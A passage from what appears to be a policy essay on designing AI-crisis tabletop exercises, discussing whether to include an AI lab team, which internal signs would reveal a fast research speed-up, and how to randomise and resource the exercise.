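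Money helps only if the race lasts long enough for the company to spend it well. Data centres and power stations can take years to build, so they might affect the outcome in the slow version but would open too late in the fast one. Money for renting existing chips in the fast version would speed up a company that officials were trying to slow.

Public funding and procurement could still give governments leverage to obtain more information, as Shamir and colleagues found. But their fictional government had already publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. A President who announced unconditional support for the American company in the first week would face the same difficulty when asked to slow it down in the second week.

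The decision about Beijing is less clear-cut. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry more dangerous. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

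Those risks would probably build up sooner in the fast version, which is a reason to start talks immediately. But telling Beijing that an American lab was working three times as fast as usual could provoke the theft or sabotage that the talks are meant to prevent. Root's model also has only two players, whereas in the exercise the lab team could refuse to slow down after American negotiators had promised that it would. A hotline carries less risk, so officials could set one up in either version.

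Officials can therefore secure the model, begin verification, start protecting the grid and open a hotline without knowing which version they are in. But they need a way to estimate the speed-up before they give the company money without conditions or decide whether to slow it down.

### Signs that would tell the versions apart

Much of what outsiders can see is the same in both versions. The company makes the same announcement and moves the same number of chips away from customers, who may face higher prices or tighter limits. AI could be writing 90% of the code in both. The table lists signs that would be more common in the fast version.

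| Sign of the fast version | Likely source | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test scores rise by about 15 points in four months, rather than 6 | Evaluators inside the company | Staff have tuned the model to the tests, or the latest training run was much larger |
| New models match old ones with far less training compute | The company's training records | Staff made one lucky discovery or copied a rival's method |
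| Researchers usually accept the model's choice of experiment, and the results hold up | Project logs and interviews with researchers | Staff give the model the easiest projects |
| AI-designed experiments use most of the research compute | The company's compute records | The model is running many experiments of little value |
| Staff finish a year's planned research in four months | Employees or whistleblowers | The original plan was too cautious, or staff are counting easy work |
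| The company abandons training runs because it has already found better methods | Researchers, or a cloud supplier that notices the interruptions | Equipment failed, or the run was going badly |

The test-score figures assume that the company normally gains 15 points a year, about Anthropic's pace before October 2025. They differ by 9 points after four months, but by only about 2 points after one month. That 2-point gap is little more than the difference between some of Anthropic's public and internal models that appear to be versions of the same system. An official who waited for a clear result would use up much of the time available in the fast version.

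Nearly all of these signs come from inside the company. A cloud supplier might notice that a training run had stopped but not know why. California's quarterly summaries don't have to include any of these signs. The officials would therefore depend on embedded evaluators, staff willing to talk, or a company prepared to open its records.

The exercise could test whether officials know what to ask for. The facilitator would write each sign on a card and hand over the card only if a player asked a source likely to have the information. The lab team would decide how fully to answer questions about its records. Officials who asked only whether the model was AGI would get no cards and would have to give the same advice in both versions.

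Participants could spend some of the time agreeing in advance what each card should lead to. Shamir and colleagues found that, without clear thresholds for declaring a crisis, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. In this exercise, a suitable rule might be to start protecting the grid before verification is complete if two signs from different sources suggest a speed-up above 1.4. The rule would sometimes cause unnecessary work, since one very large training run could produce more than one sign.

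The organisers should assign groups to the two versions at random. RAND ran the original exercise six times, which would allow three groups for each version. If three of the six groups would recommend slowing the company whatever their fact sheet contained, there would be a one in 20 chance of all three being assigned to the fast version. With ten groups, five of which would always recommend slowing down, the chance of the same split falls to one in 252. Real results would be less clear-cut, so the organisers would need more than ten runs.

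If the advice was the same in both versions, as strategy was in the CSIS trial, the list of cards would help show whether the officials had learned of the speed-up and decided it didn't matter, or had never asked about it.

### What including the lab costs

Adding a lab team makes the exercise much harder to prepare. Even if the team can only move 20 units or none, its decisions on compute, experiments and Washington have 12 possible combinations, or 24 with two versions of the hidden facts. The organisers would have to work out what the officials would hear in each case, whereas RAND's original exercise can give every group the same opening. They could save work by fixing some of the lab's decisions in advance, but that would leave the team with fewer decisions to make.

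The organisers would also have to guess how these decisions affect the lab. If the team in the fast version doesn't let the model choose experiments, for example, the speed-up should fall, but nobody knows by how much. The fact sheet would give a single number anyway. Players who spent an afternoon in the fast version might go back to work believing that experts expect a speed-up of 3, or that a dangerous model really is four months away. It would help to show everyone both fact sheets afterwards and explain which numbers came from measurements and which the organisers made up.

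Making the lab realistic is also difficult. Current lab staff know best how their companies make decisions, but they can't discuss much of it, and their employers have an interest in how officials see them. Former staff can be franker, though their knowledge may be out of date, and some left after a dispute. The organisers could recruit people from rival labs and have outside evaluators such as METR check the fact sheets. But if every realistic detail comes from the industry, officials may practise the kind of cooperation the companies would like.

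The most direct drawback of adding a turn for the lab is that it leaves less time for the others. If three turns share a two-hour session equally, each of RAND's original turns gets 40 minutes instead of 60. The officials would probably have less time to discuss what to tell allies, whether to move forces near Taiwan, or how to respond if China attacked a data centre. Only governments can make those decisions, and a security exercise that neglected them would lose more than it gained by including the lab. The AI Futures Project allows four hours, but cabinet-level officials rarely have that long. The lab team could save them some time by playing its turn before they arrive, but they would still need to question the team during the session.

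Including the lab isn't worthwhile for some exercises. Those using RAND's Viral Uplift scenario can leave it out when the main question is how quickly hospitals and governments could detect an outbreak. The same is true of an exercise about restoring electricity after a cyberattack, or about how an army should reorganise over five years to use AI that is already on sale. In the second turn of the FlowGPT exercise, officials face a rival model whose weights anyone can download. They no longer have the leverage they had over the first developer, so a lab team could do little to contain the model.

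Organisers can check with little effort whether an exercise needs to include the lab before they recruit anyone. They can write down the advice they expect officials to give, then test it with a speed-up of 1.2 and again with 3, adding a reporting delay of a few months each time. If the advice holds in both cases, the lab can stay out of the exercise. If it changes, adding even a one-page fact sheet and one player as the lab's chief executive would let officials discover the problem before a real crisis.
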